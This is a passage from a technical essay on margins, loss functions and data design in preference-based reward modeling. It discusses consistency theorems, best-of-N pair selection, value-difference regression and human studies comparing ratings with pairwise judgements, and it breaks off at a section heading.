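With a margin of 1, model Q, which scores A, B and C at 3, 2.9 and 2.8, has hinge losses of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on the three pairs. Multiplying every score by 10 reduces all three losses to 0 without changing the ranking. If nothing limits the size of the scores and the comparisons don't contradict each other, any scores in the right order will satisfy any positive margin, whether 0.001, 1 or 1,000, once they are scaled up far enough.

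A margin therefore needs a cost on large scores to have any effect. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999), in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, built one in. They adapted the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with as much room between them as possible, to the problem of putting items in order. Their basic version scores an item as a weighted sum of its features, w · x. For each pair in which item 1 ranks above item 2, they require

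w · (x₁ − x₂) ≥ 1 − ξ,

where ξ is zero or positive and measures how far the pair falls short. Training minimizes

‖w‖² + C · (sum of all ξ).

The smallest ξ that satisfies the constraint is the hinge loss with a margin of 1. The term ‖w‖², the squared length of the weight vector, penalizes large weights and hence large scores, and C sets the penalty for violations.

If we replace the margin of 1 with m and write w as m times a vector v, dividing the whole objective by m² gives the original problem for v, with C/m in place of C. In this method, the ranking therefore depends on the margin and C only through the ratio C/m. For example, a margin of 10 with C = 10 gives the same ranking as a margin of 1 with C = 1, but every score is 10 times as large.

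The logistic loss has a built-in scale, since a gap of 1 always corresponds to 73% agreement. But the scores themselves may contain an arbitrary multiplier, such as β in DPO. In DPO, widening the gap by 1 multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. Two developers who both report a margin of 1 may therefore be requiring very different changes in those odds.

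### Unanimous comparisons

If every judge prefers A, the hinge loss reaches zero at a gap of 1 and training stops there. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so it keeps widening the gap, though its gradient shrinks from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at a gap of 10. If nothing else limits the scores, the gap grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to it. Subtracting a margin from the gap in the logistic loss delays this slowdown but doesn't stop the growth.

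Judges are often unanimous only because there are few of them. If 80% of all judges prefer A, five judges chosen at random will all prefer it 33% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite instead of 1.39. Reward models are usually trained on only one judgment per pair, so nearly every pair in their data is unanimous, and the gap depends on whatever else limits the scores: features shared with other answers, a penalty on large weights, or when the developer stops training.

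A common way to keep the gap finite is to put a Gaussian prior on the scores, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of each score. With a variance of 1, the gap that minimises the penalised loss is 0.68 after one comparison in A's favour, 1.63 after five and 3.36 after fifty. The gap therefore depends partly on the amount of evidence, so one comparison and fifty unanimous ones give different gaps even if the difference in quality is the same.

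### Large-margin ranking before 2010

Herbrich and colleagues justified their margin with a bound on errors on new pairs. They prove that, for a given class of scoring functions, if a function orders every training pair correctly, the bound gets tighter as the smallest score gap within a pair gets wider. A slightly different sample could more easily reverse a narrow gap. The margin here protects against such errors and doesn't measure how much better one item is than the other.

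Herbrich and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 artificial points sorted into five ranks, training on between 5 and 45 of them. It learned faster than a support vector classifier that treated the ranks as unrelated categories. It did about as well as ordinary regression on the rank numbers, and they attribute this to the spacing of the ranks, which happened to match the tolerance they had set for the regression. They also ranked 107 documents for a single medical query, training on 6 to 24 of them, and the method again beat the classifier. That experiment is too small to show much, but it is an early example of using preference learning to sort documents by relevance.

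In *Ranking with Large Margin Principle* (2002), Amnon Shashua and Anat Levin compare two approaches to sorting items into k grades. The first uses a single margin and maximizes it between the two closest neighbouring grades. The second allows k − 1 different margins, one for each boundary, and maximizes their sum. They report that both beat existing methods on image classification and on predicting a person's ratings from other people's.

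Thorsten Joachims's ranking support vector machine dates from the same year. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues, 2022) credits him with the standard pairwise form of the hinge loss and uses it to train models that predict the costs in an optimization problem. A small example shows why.

Suppose you can choose either, both or neither of two projects, with true costs of 2 and −5 (a negative cost is a profit). The best choice is the second project alone. One model predicts costs of −1 and 1, and another predicts 5 and −11. Both are off by 3 on the first project and 6 on the second, so their squared errors are equal. The first model's predictions lead you to choose the first project alone, with a regret of 7, while the second model's lead you to the best choice. If we compare the best choice with each alternative using a margin of 0, the pairwise losses add up to 4 for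 the first model and 0 for the second. The second model's loss would still be 0 with a margin of 5.

In 2006 Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich brought margins to learning from demonstrators with *maximum margin planning*. The demonstrated path must score higher than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how bad the alternative is. A route that leaves the demonstrated one for a single step might have to score at least 1 lower, and a route that leaves it for ten steps at least 10 lower. Once a penalty on the weights fixes the scale, the ratio between those margins indicates which mistakes matter more, which a uniform margin cannot do. But the designer has to supply the measure of badness, and the learned reward will inherit any faults in it.

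### Whether the lowest loss gives the best ranking

The hinge and logistic losses are substitutes for the number of misordered pairs, which is hard to minimize directly because it jumps whenever two scores cross. Both losses are *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never passes below the curve, and this makes them easy to minimize. A loss is *consistent* if minimizing it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, also produces the best possible ranking.

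For a single pair, all three losses give the majority's choice the higher score. With three items, the hinge loss for each pair is still lowest at a gap of 1, but the three gaps can't all be 1. If the first item leads the second by 1 and the second leads the third by 1, then the first leads the third by 2. The scores therefore have to compromise between pairs, and the compromise can change the order of the items.

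Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove that it sometimes is. In their setting each item has some probability of a positive label, and training compares positive items with negative ones. Suppose judges mark three answers as good independently, with probabilities 70%, 50% and 40%, which satisfy the conditions of their counterexample. If we keep only the pairs in which one answer was marked good and the other bad, the 50% answer beats the 40% answer in 60% of the comparisons between them.

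The hinge loss is lowest when the scores are 1, 0 and 0, which ties the lower two answers. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give the right order and reduce the loss on the 50% and 40% answers from 0.50 to 0.40. But they would also widen the gap between the 70% and 40% answers from 1 to 2. The 40% answer sometimes wins that comparison, and the loss from those upsets would rise from 0.24 to 0.36. The total loss would rise from 1.04 to 1.06, so minimizing the hinge loss produces the tie however much data we collect.

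The logistic loss gives the right order here, with gaps of 0.85 and 0.41. Gao and Zhou prove that it always does in this setting, as does any loss that is convex, smooth and never increasing, with a downward slope at zero. The logistic loss with a fixed margin, the squared hinge loss, and a hinge loss whose corner we replace with a short curve all meet these conditions. If the curve runs from 0.9 to 1.1, the 50% answer in the example correctly scores 0.13 above the 40% answer. But halving the length of the curve halves that gap, so the size of the gap comes from how much we rounded the corner.

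We cannot tell from consistency alone how close to its minimum the loss must get. For the logistic loss, Gao and Zhou prove that the excess ranking error is at most twice the square root of the excess loss. To guarantee an error within 2 percentage points of the best possible using this bound, we need an average loss within 0.0001 of its minimum. When labels contain no noise, the bound is much tighter, and the plain hinge loss also becomes consistent.

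#### A failure that includes the logistic loss

In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They seek the order that contradicts the fewest judgements, weighted by importance. When preferences can form cycles, finding that order is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which is widely doubted, no loss that can be minimized efficiently will always find it. They also show that convex pairwise losses can fail even where the right order is easy to see.

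Their proof uses judgements in these proportions:

| Judgement | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Item 1 over item 2 | 25 |
| Item 2 over item 3 | 1 |
| Item 1 over item 3 | 50 |
| Item 3 over item 1 | 24 |

The order 1, 2, 3 contradicts only the 24 judgements in the last row. Minimizing the logistic loss puts item 1 first, item 3 a little behind it (by 0.79) and item 2 far behind (by 3.26), even though nobody preferred item 3 to item 2. Subtracting a margin of 1 makes the mistake slightly larger, and the hinge loss ties items 2 and 3. Duchi and colleagues prove that neither weighting the pairs by importance nor using a margin that grows with importance can fix this for convex losses in general.

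The logistic answer is still reasonable. Item 2 lost all 25 of its comparisons with item 1, while item 3 won about a third of its own. Item 3 looks better against this shared opponent, and that evidence outweighs their single direct comparison. The mistake is also small, since the order 1, 3, 2 contradicts 25 judgements instead of 24.

Duchi and colleagues call this data "low-noise" because item 1's net lead over item 3, 26 judgements, is at least as large as its lead over item 2 plus item 2's lead over item 3. That definition counts judgements, so it mixes how often people compared a pair with how strongly they agreed. In percentage terms, item 1 always beats item 2 and item 2 always beats item 3, but item 1 beats item 3 only 68% of the time, a pattern that no Bradley–Terry scores could produce. In Gao and Zhou's setting, the comparisons always fit the Bradley–Terry model, because an item's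 score can be the log-odds of its getting a positive label. The two results are therefore compatible, since the logistic loss recovers the order when its assumption about judges holds but may not otherwise.

Duchi and colleagues fix some of these cases with a linear loss plus a penalty on large scores. With a squared penalty, this amounts to scoring each item by its net wins, meaning its wins minus its losses. Here the scores are 51, −24 and −27, which is the right order, though the last two differ by only 3. They prove that, if the majorities contain no cycle, the method works exactly when the net wins agree with the majority on every pair.

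In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (2013), Duchi, Mackey and Jordan generalize the earlier negative results and recommend combining judgements before fitting a model. A search engine, for instance, could average many users' partial preferences for the same query into one complete set before training. They prove that this can restore consistency, but it requires many judgements about the same items, which most reward-model datasets lack.

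These theorems all assume that each item's score can be set freely. A real reward model computes scores from shared features, so it may be unable to represent the best scores, whichever loss is used. For language models, I expect this limit to matter more often than the choice between hinge and logistic loss, but the theorems do not establish this.

### Choosing pairs by best-of-N

The gaps also depend on which pairs the judges see. Developers often build comparisons with best-of-N, pairing the best of N answers with either the worst or a random one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a reward model learns from such pairs under the logistic loss.

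They begin with a simplified version in which the losing answer is a fresh sample from the same language model. With unlimited data, the learned score of an answer y is then

r(y) = log(P_best(y) / P_base(y)) + constant,

where P_base(y) is the probability that the language model writes y, and P_best(y) is the probability that y is the best of N samples. If the loser is instead the worst of a separate set of N samples, the probability of being the worst replaces P_base. Pukdee and colleagues prove that both versions keep the true order for every N.

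The same is not true of the gaps. Suppose a language model writes A, B and C a third of the time each, and their true rewards are again 3, 2 and 0. The formulas then give these gaps:

| How the pairs are chosen | A over B | B over C |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 2 |
| Best of 2, fresh sample | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| Best of 4, fresh sample | 1.47 | 2.71 |
| Best of 16, fresh sample | 6.49 | 11.09 |
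| Best of 4, worst of 4 | 4.17 | 4.17 |

The gaps depend on N and on how often the language model writes each answer. The gap between two answers grows with the probability of the answers that rank between them. The formulas don't use the size of the true rewards, so if A were worth 10, every row except the first would stay the same.

Under a KL penalty with β = 1 and fresh-sample pairs, the formula for the trained policy reduces to P_best, so training on best-of-4 pairs gives the same mix of answers as best-of-4 sampling. Raising N from 4 to 16 therefore shifts the policy much further toward highly ranked answers, even if β stays the same.

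In the simplified version, the losing sample is sometimes better than the winner, and these mislabelled pairs keep the gaps finite. In practice, both answers come from the same N samples, so if the judge makes no errors, no pair is mislabelled and the gaps grow without limit unless something bounds the scores. For bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned gaps approach those of the simplified version as N grows.

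A larger N also makes some comparisons very rare. In the fresh-sample version of the example, B is compared with C in about 10% of usable pairs when N is 4, and in fewer than 0.1% when N is 16, because A almost always wins. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when the capacity to generate answers is limited. Their experiments on synthetic and real preference data support the predicted effect of sample size.

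### When winning lowers a score

All three losses depend only on the gap between the two items' scores, so an item's score can fall after it wins a comparison, as long as the other item's score falls further.

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, show this with a model that has only two weights. Item a has features (1, 0), item b has (2, 0) and item c has (0, 1). Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.8, so the scores are 1, 2 and 0.8. A judge now prefers a to b. Since b has more of the first feature, training lowers the first weight. One logistic step of size 1 takes it from 1 to 0.27, and the scores become 0.27, 0.54 and 0.8. The gap between a and b moves in the right direction, from −1 to −0.27. But a's score falls by almost three quarters even though the judge preferred it, and a now ranks below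 c, which was not in the comparison.

For any model of this kind, a gradient step changes the winner's score in proportion to

x_a · x_a − x_a · x_b,

so the score falls whenever the winner's features overlap more with the loser's than with themselves, as happens here (2 against 1). The gap changes in proportion to the squared distance between the two sets of features, which is never negative. Training on a comparison thus improves that pair, at least for small steps, and guarantees nothing about how the winner ranks against everything else. Fageot and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models can become less likely to write an answer after training on a comparison that it won.

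The plain Bradley–Terry model with a Gaussian prior doesn't have this problem. Each item has its own score, and Fageot and colleagues prove that an additional win never lowers it. But the model can't generalize, so an item that nobody has compared gets a score of 0. They also identify a class of models that generalize and keep the guarantee. One example scores a video as the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own. When two videos from the same channel are compared, the channel's score cancels out of the gap, so the comparison can't lower the winner's score through a feature it shares with the loser. In their experiments on synthetic data, such models were more accurate than plain Bradley–Terry, especially when comparisons were few. The guarantee covers linear models whose features meet a specific mathematical condition, but not large neural networks.

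## Matched tests on the same data: fitting scores against fitting differences

Developers sometimes have a number for every answer before training, such as a human rating, a test result or another model's score. They can fit a reward model to the numbers or to the differences between them. Training both ways on the same data shows whether pairing itself helps.

The two-project example from the previous section shows what is at stake. The two projects give four options, and each prediction of the projects' costs implies a cost for every option:

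| Option | True cost | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Second only | −5 | 1 | −11 |
| Both | −3 | 0 | −6 |

Both predictions have a total squared error of 54, yet only the second leads to the best choice.

Comparing options doesn't automatically fix this. Mandi and colleagues, who constructed the example, also try a *squared-difference loss*, which squares the error in the predicted gap between the best option and each of the others. The two predictions tie again, at 126. (The paper prints 94, but its terms add up to 126.) Wherever one prediction is too high, the other is too low by the same amount, and squaring removes the sign. The hinge loss separated them in the previous section because it penalizes errors that reverse a gap but not errors that widen it. So a "pairwise" loss may fit the sizes of the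 gaps or only their direction, and the two can give different results.

Mandi and colleagues compared these losses on finding the cheapest route across a 5 × 5 grid. They used a linear model to predict the cost of each step from a set of features, and varied how far the true costs departed from a linear rule. The table gives regret as a percentage of the cheapest route's cost, averaged over ten runs.

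| What the loss fits | Linear costs | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each step | 15.5% | 10.4% | 28.5% |
| Cost of each whole route | 15.5% | 19.3% | 178.2% |
| Differences between routes | 16.0% | 17.9% | 61.8% |
| Order of routes (hinge) | 16.4% | 8.1% | 12.8% |

Fitting the costs directly worked slightly better than either pairwise loss when the model could represent the costs, but fitting their order worked far better when it couldn't. The ranking of the losses also depends on the task. In a problem of scheduling jobs around energy prices, the squared-difference loss had a regret of 1.63% and the hinge loss 1.65%, compared with 2.51% for fitting the total cost of each schedule.

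### Value regression and value-difference regression

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) work out when fitting differences should help. Their data consist of N_x contexts (prompts, for a language model) with N_a actions (answers) each, for a total of N = N_x · N_a actions. Each action has a noisy numerical reward r.

*Value regression* chooses the scoring function f that minimizes the average of

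(f(x, a) − r)².

*Value-difference regression* takes every pair of actions a and a′ in the same context and minimizes the average of

((f(x, a) − f(x, a′)) − (r − r′))².

Both use the same rewards, and both use the sizes of the gaps. The difference lies in what happens to a shift that affects every action in a context equally. Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward has the form

r*(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b(x),

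where the model can represent f* but not necessarily b. Subtracting the rewards of two actions in the same context removes b(x), whatever it is. Nothing useful for choosing between the actions disappears with it.

A shift like this may occur when a hard question lowers the ratings of all its answers, or when one strict rater marks them all. Suppose a reward model's score is a linear function of the number of worked steps in an answer. An easy question has answers with 1 and 2 steps, rated 8 and 9. A hard question has answers with 4 and 5 steps, rated 2 and 3. For both questions, the answer with one more step earns one more point. But the best line through all four ratings has a slope of −1.7, because the hard question has both longer answers and lower ratings. Value regression therefore scores the worse answer to each question higher, and collecting more data with the same pattern wouldn't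 help. Value-difference regression gets a slope of 1 and scores the better answers higher.

Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen in their setting too. They construct a case where value regression very probably keeps choosing badly no matter how many contexts it has, while the probability that value-difference regression has any regret shrinks exponentially with the number of contexts.

The shift can also be removed without pairing. The squared-difference loss over all pairs equals, up to a constant factor, the squared loss after subtracting each prompt's average error, so value regression with a separate constant for each prompt would give the same result. Removing the shift means the scores no longer show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, which order consistency requires.

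### Bias against variance

*Bias* is error that remains no matter how much data we collect, and *variance* is error from a limited, noisy sample. Value-difference regression removes the bias that a shift causes but may increase the variance.

Lee and colleagues first suppose that the learner chooses from a finite list of scoring functions. They bound the mean squared error of the scores after subtracting each context's average, so only errors in the gaps count. Without constant factors and a logarithmic term, the bounds are

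- value regression: ε + (F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N
- value-difference regression: F²/N_x + (F·R + σ²)/N.

Here ε is the squared error of the best function on the list, F is the largest score on the list, R is the largest possible reward, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The shift counts towards ε and can make R much larger than F. For example, with F = 1, R = 10, σ² = 1 and 8 actions in each of 200 contexts, the bounds are 0.056 plus ε for value regression and 0.012 for value-difference regression. The F²/N_x term is the same in both, because the learner finds out little about new contexts from seeing more actions in the old ones.

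A small error in the gaps limits regret only if the data cover the right actions. The regret of the greedy policy is at most

2 · √(C − 1) · √(error in the gaps),

where C is large if actions that might come out on top are rare in the data. With two equally common actions, C is 2. If one of them makes up only 1% of the data, C is 100 and the bound is about ten times as large.

For linear scoring functions, neither method is always better. The simplified bounds are

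- value regression: ε + σ²d/N + R²α²d/N², plus terms that vanish when ε is 0
- value-difference regression: σ²d′/N + R²α′²d′/N².

Here d is the number of features, and d′ is the number of independent ways actions in the same context can differ. The numbers α and α′ grow when the data rarely cover some direction in the space of features or of feature differences.

One of the paper's examples shows how fitting differences can lose information. It has one context and two actions. The single feature is 1 for the first action and 2 for the second, and an action's score is a weight times its feature. The second action makes up only 1% of the data. If the model is correct, every reward for the first action helps estimate the weight, and therefore the second action's value. Value-difference regression learns only from pairs that contain both actions, about 2% of all pairs. In the bounds, α² is 3.9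 and α′² is 50.5. But value regression gets its advantage by assuming that the second action earns exactly twice as much as the first. If both rewards were shifted by 5, it could no longer correctly infer the second action's value from the first action's rewards.

The α terms shrink with the square of the sample size, so this disadvantage should fade quickly as data accumulate. The guarantees are also upper bounds, so the method with the better one may not perform better in practice.

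### A simulated test

Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off on simulated problems with 200 contexts and 8 sampled actions per context. The possible actions were the corners of a cube, and an action's true value in each context depended only on which of two opposite faces it lay on. The policy that generated the data favoured one face in each context and sampled the other with a small probability. They also added a shift of adjustable size that the linear model couldn't represent.

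The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of value-difference regression, so a positive number means that value-difference regression had lower regret. The true values have a root mean square of 1.

| Chance of sampling the other face | No shift | Shift 0.25 | Shift 0.5 | Shift 1 | Shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
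| 10% | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.198 |

Without a shift, value regression had lower regret than fitting differences in all eight simulated problems, at every sampling rate above zero. As the shift grew, fitting differences became the better method. At a 2% sampling rate, this change happened at a shift of about 0.25, where the measured advantage of 0.0014 was no larger than its margin of error.

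However, using differences when there was no shift made results worse by at most 0.004, provided that the data contained some useful comparisons, while ignoring a large shift made them worse by up to 0.249. Few comparisons were needed. At a 2% sampling rate, only about 30 of the 200 contexts would contain actions from both faces. With no such contexts, using differences failed badly, and value regression was no worse, even under a large shift.

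The two methods never differed by more than 0.005 when the data contained both faces equally often. A shift biases value regression only if it correlates with the features of the actions, and sampling both faces equally often removed that correlation.

In a second experiment, the other face appeared 2% of the time and there was no shift, but the true value now depended to varying degrees on the cube's other two coordinates, which the data covered well. When it depended only on those two, both methods had a regret of only 0.0003. So a dataset needs answers to the same prompt that vary specifically in whatever makes one better than another.

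A developer usually doesn't know how large the shift is, so Lee and colleagues also trained on weighted mixtures of the two losses and chose the weight that best predicted differences in held-out contexts. Choosing by error in the scores would favour models that had learned the shift. The chosen mixture did about as well as the better of the two methods whenever the data included both faces. It did poorly when one face was missing, because the held-out contexts lacked the same comparisons.

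### A test with language-model answers

The same paper includes a test in which a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Lee and colleagues took the numerical rewards from an existing reward model, and ran the test separately with three such models, two from the Skywork series and one called ArmoRM. They summarized each answer by 3,072 numbers from inside the language model and fitted linear scoring functions to these numbers.

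Both methods trained on the same answers to 800 prompts, with 2 to 512 rewards per prompt. The experimenters used the fitted scores to pick one of the 1,000 answers to each of the other 200 prompts, and measured regret in the reward model's own scores. They repeated this with five random splits of the prompts and tuned the penalty on large weights separately for each method.

With 64 or more answers per prompt, value-difference regression had clearly lower regret for all three reward sources. At 512 answers, it cut regret by 9.7% and 13.0% for the two Skywork models and by 24.0% for ArmoRM. Lee and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on how many answers to each prompt have rewards.

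This is good evidence that fitting differences can help on real text, but the conditions were unusual. The test used 64 answers to each of 800 prompts, or 51,200 rewards, and few projects would pay people to rate 64 answers to the same question. The rewards also came from a model, so the test leaves out the inconsistency of human raters. It also doesn't establish why differences helped. A shift in rewards between prompts is a plausible reason, since value regression had only one constant for all prompts, but the experiment didn't measure that shift.

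### Keeping only the order

Value-difference regression keeps the size of each gap, but many developers who have numerical rewards reduce them to "better" and "worse". In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) had exact rewards for simulated robot tasks such as opening a door, but trained their reward model with a logistic loss on which of two states had the higher reward. They argue that the absolute scale of rewards has no general meaning, and that comparisons let tasks with different scales share one model. The model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the task's range.

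Their argument justifies ignoring a constant added to every reward or a multiplier common to all of them, but not the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Those sizes can determine which path is best when a robot collects rewards over many steps, and even comparisons without mistakes don't reveal them.

Lee and colleagues report one small test of training on order alone. They trained models to guide a search through the steps of competition mathematics problems, using either numerical estimates of each step's value or "better" and "worse" labels derived from those estimates. With linear scoring, the search solved 16 of 100 problems when guided by the model trained on labels and 15 when guided by the model trained on numbers. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. Each result came from a single search run, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

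Earlier evidence is also mixed. Lee and colleagues cite work in which preference training beat regression on mathematical reasoning and on ranking the quality of recorded speech. But Christiano and colleagues found no consistent winner in their 2017 experiments on Atari games.

### When the best answer is clearly best

The same error in the scores can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how close the competition is. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, express this as a *margin condition* on the data. The margin here is how far the probability of preferring the best answer exceeds one half, so it describes the judges and the answers, and no designer puts it into the loss. The condition requires that, when the best answer meets any other, the share of prompts on which the margin is at most t is no more than

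c · t^(α/(1−α)),

for some constant c and some α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, halving t halves the permitted share. As α approaches 1, near-ties all but disappear.

Let E be the mean squared error of the learned scores, after removing any shift common to all answers to a prompt. Luo and colleagues prove that the regret from picking the top-scored answer is at most a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)), compared with E^(1/3) without the condition. If E is 0.001 and we ignore the constants, the bound falls from 0.1 towards 0.001 as α approaches 1.

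That comparison starts from a looser bound than necessary. The reward lost on a prompt can't exceed the error on the best answer plus the error on the chosen one. With no condition on the data, this makes regret at most proportional to E^(1/2), or about 0.03 in the example. The theorem improves on this bound only if α is above 0.5. Clear preferences still help, because a wrong choice requires errors at least as large as the gap, and errors that large are rare if the scores are accurate on average.

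They also reduce the number of comparisons the guarantee requires. Suppose the reward depends on 10 inputs and is fairly smooth (β = 2 in the paper's notation). Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the guaranteed regret without the condition takes about 2 million times as many comparisons. That factor falls toward 128 as α approaches 1. With the simpler E^(1/2) bound, the factor is about 16,000. These figures are too pessimistic for planning a dataset, but they show how much the difficulty depends on near-ties.

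Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the outcome probabilities with random values between 40% and 60% in a share of these comparisons that ranged from 10% to 80%. Regret rose and became more variable as this share grew. But they replaced the probabilities regardless of the true gap between the two actions, so the simulation shows the harm from unreliable labels rather than from actions that really are close in quality.

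None of this favours comparisons over ratings, because the theorem takes the error in the scores as given, whichever method produced them. Clear preferences would therefore help value regression too.

### What accurate scores guarantee

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, make a case for fitting scores directly. If a model's scores are close to the true ones, the Bradley–Terry probabilities calculated from them must also be close to the true probabilities. The logistic function never rises by more than a quarter of the change in the score gap, which limits the damage. Their lemma puts the average error in the probability at no more than

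¼ · √(2 · mean squared error).

That constant is too small when one answer's error is positive and the other's is negative. Model R from the earlier sections scores A 0.6 too low and B 0.5 too high, so it gives A a 47% chance of beating B when the true chance is 73%. The error is 0.26, but the formula's limit is only 0.20. Half the square root of the mean squared error is a limit that holds for any errors, and here it is 0.28.

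Even with the right constant, the lemma limits errors in probabilities but doesn't ensure the right order. R stays within the corrected limit and still ranks B above A. The same reasoning does limit how often large gaps are reversed. Reversing a gap of size g requires the two scores' errors to total at least g, so the share of such pairs in the wrong order can't exceed 4 · (mean squared error)/g². With a root-mean-square error of 0.2, that is at most 16% of pairs with a true gap of 1. For a gap of 0.4 the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing, so accurate scores protect the ranking best when the data contain few near-ties.

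A good ranking also doesn't require accurate scores. Training a model to remove an error shared by all answers to a prompt could use up capacity it needs to tell the answers apart.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of training. They trained one network on comparisons with the logistic loss and, at the same time, on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness with a squared loss. On RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models, the score learned from comparisons improved from 64.2 to 71.0 with 40,000 comparisons and from 68.2 to 72.8 with 400,000. But the joint model also had more data, about 20,000 ratings in the smaller experiment and 240,000 in the larger one, so the gain could come from the ratings themselves rather than from combining the losses. A matched test would have to give the comparison-only model the same ratings, converted into pairs.

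## Studies of human judges: rating one answer against comparing two

Subtracting one answer's rating from another's gives a preference between the two, but a person who compares the answers directly may not pick the one they would have rated higher. Developers who collect comparisons usually assume that people compare more reliably than they rate. Ratings and comparisons both lose information, and which loses more depends on the task.

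### Scales and bits

Ratings can rank answers in the wrong order when people use the scale differently. Suppose Ann and Ben both think that answer A is better than answer B. Ann is strict and would rate them 4 and 3 out of 7, while Ben is generous and would rate them 6 and 5. If Ann rates only A and Ben rates only B, B gets the higher score, 5 to 4. This can't happen if the same person rates both answers or compares them.

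Comparisons don't need a rating scale, but they give less information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while a rating from 1 to 7 can carry up to 2.8. If we already expect one answer to win 90% of the time, the choice carries only 0.47 bits on average.

Reporting only which answer is better loses the most information when the gap in quality is large. Suppose a judge privately scores both answers, with normally distributed errors, and reports only which score was higher. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, that report contains 64% of the statistical information that the two scores contain about the size of the gap. It contains 13% when the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the error in the gap, and 1.5% when the true gap is three times that standard deviation. If people really compared answers this way, a developer would always do better to ask for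 the scores.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people make fewer mistakes when they compare two items than when they score each one. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, and randomly assigned each worker to score items or compare them in pairs. They then converted the scores into comparisons and tallied the mistakes, counting a tied score as half a mistake. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and judging the relevance of image-search results, have no right answer, so for those the error is how often workers disagreed.

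| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
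| Search relevance | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing had a lower error than rating in every task, so people don't compare by scoring each item and subtracting. For example, someone may know that one pair of cities is farther apart than another without knowing either distance. But the advantage was only 2 percentage points for taglines, the smallest of any task, and 5 points for search relevance. Those two tasks are the most like judging a language model's answers.

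The time savings are also smaller than they look. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) re-tests data from these experiments, and its response counts imply that each worker made ten comparisons to cover the 20 search results. At that rate, each comparison took 10.5 seconds, against 9.3 seconds for each score, so comparing was quicker in that task because it required half as many answers. For spelling and distances, comparing took less than a third of the time, which is more than halving the number of answers would save.

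Fewer mistakes per judgement don't settle which method is better, because each comparison also says less. Shah and colleagues work out the error that remains after combining n judgements spread evenly over d items, using the best possible method in the worst case. With normally distributed noise of variance σ_s² in the scores and σ_c² in the comparisons, the squared error per item is

- scoring: dσ_s²/n
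- comparing: between 0.0008κ · dσ_c²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_c²/n.

The number κ is at most ¼, and it shrinks when the items differ so much that the comparisons become predictable. Comparing has the smaller error if its noise is "low enough", and collecting more judgements doesn't change the threshold, because both errors fall in proportion to 1/n. But the theorem bounds the threshold only loosely. Comparing is guaranteed to have the smaller error only if the scores have at least 80 times the noise variance of the comparisons, and scoring is guaranteed to have it only if the comparisons have at least 5,000 times the noise variance of the scores. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

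They also estimated the true values in three of the tasks from five randomly chosen workers at a time. Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three, with a rank correlation with the true values of 0.55 against 0.09 for scoring in the distance task, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes, and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling. Comparisons also had the lower squared error for distances and notes, while scoring was trivially better for spelling (0.350 to 0.358). They had first rescaled both sets of estimates to run from −1 to 1, which removes any advantage scoring has in estimating the absolute level.

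The rank correlations matter most for a reward model that only has to pick the best answer, and they favour comparing two answers over rating one. However, these estimates come from pooling several workers' judgements of the same few items, and most reward-model datasets have only one judgement per pair.

### Experts and captions

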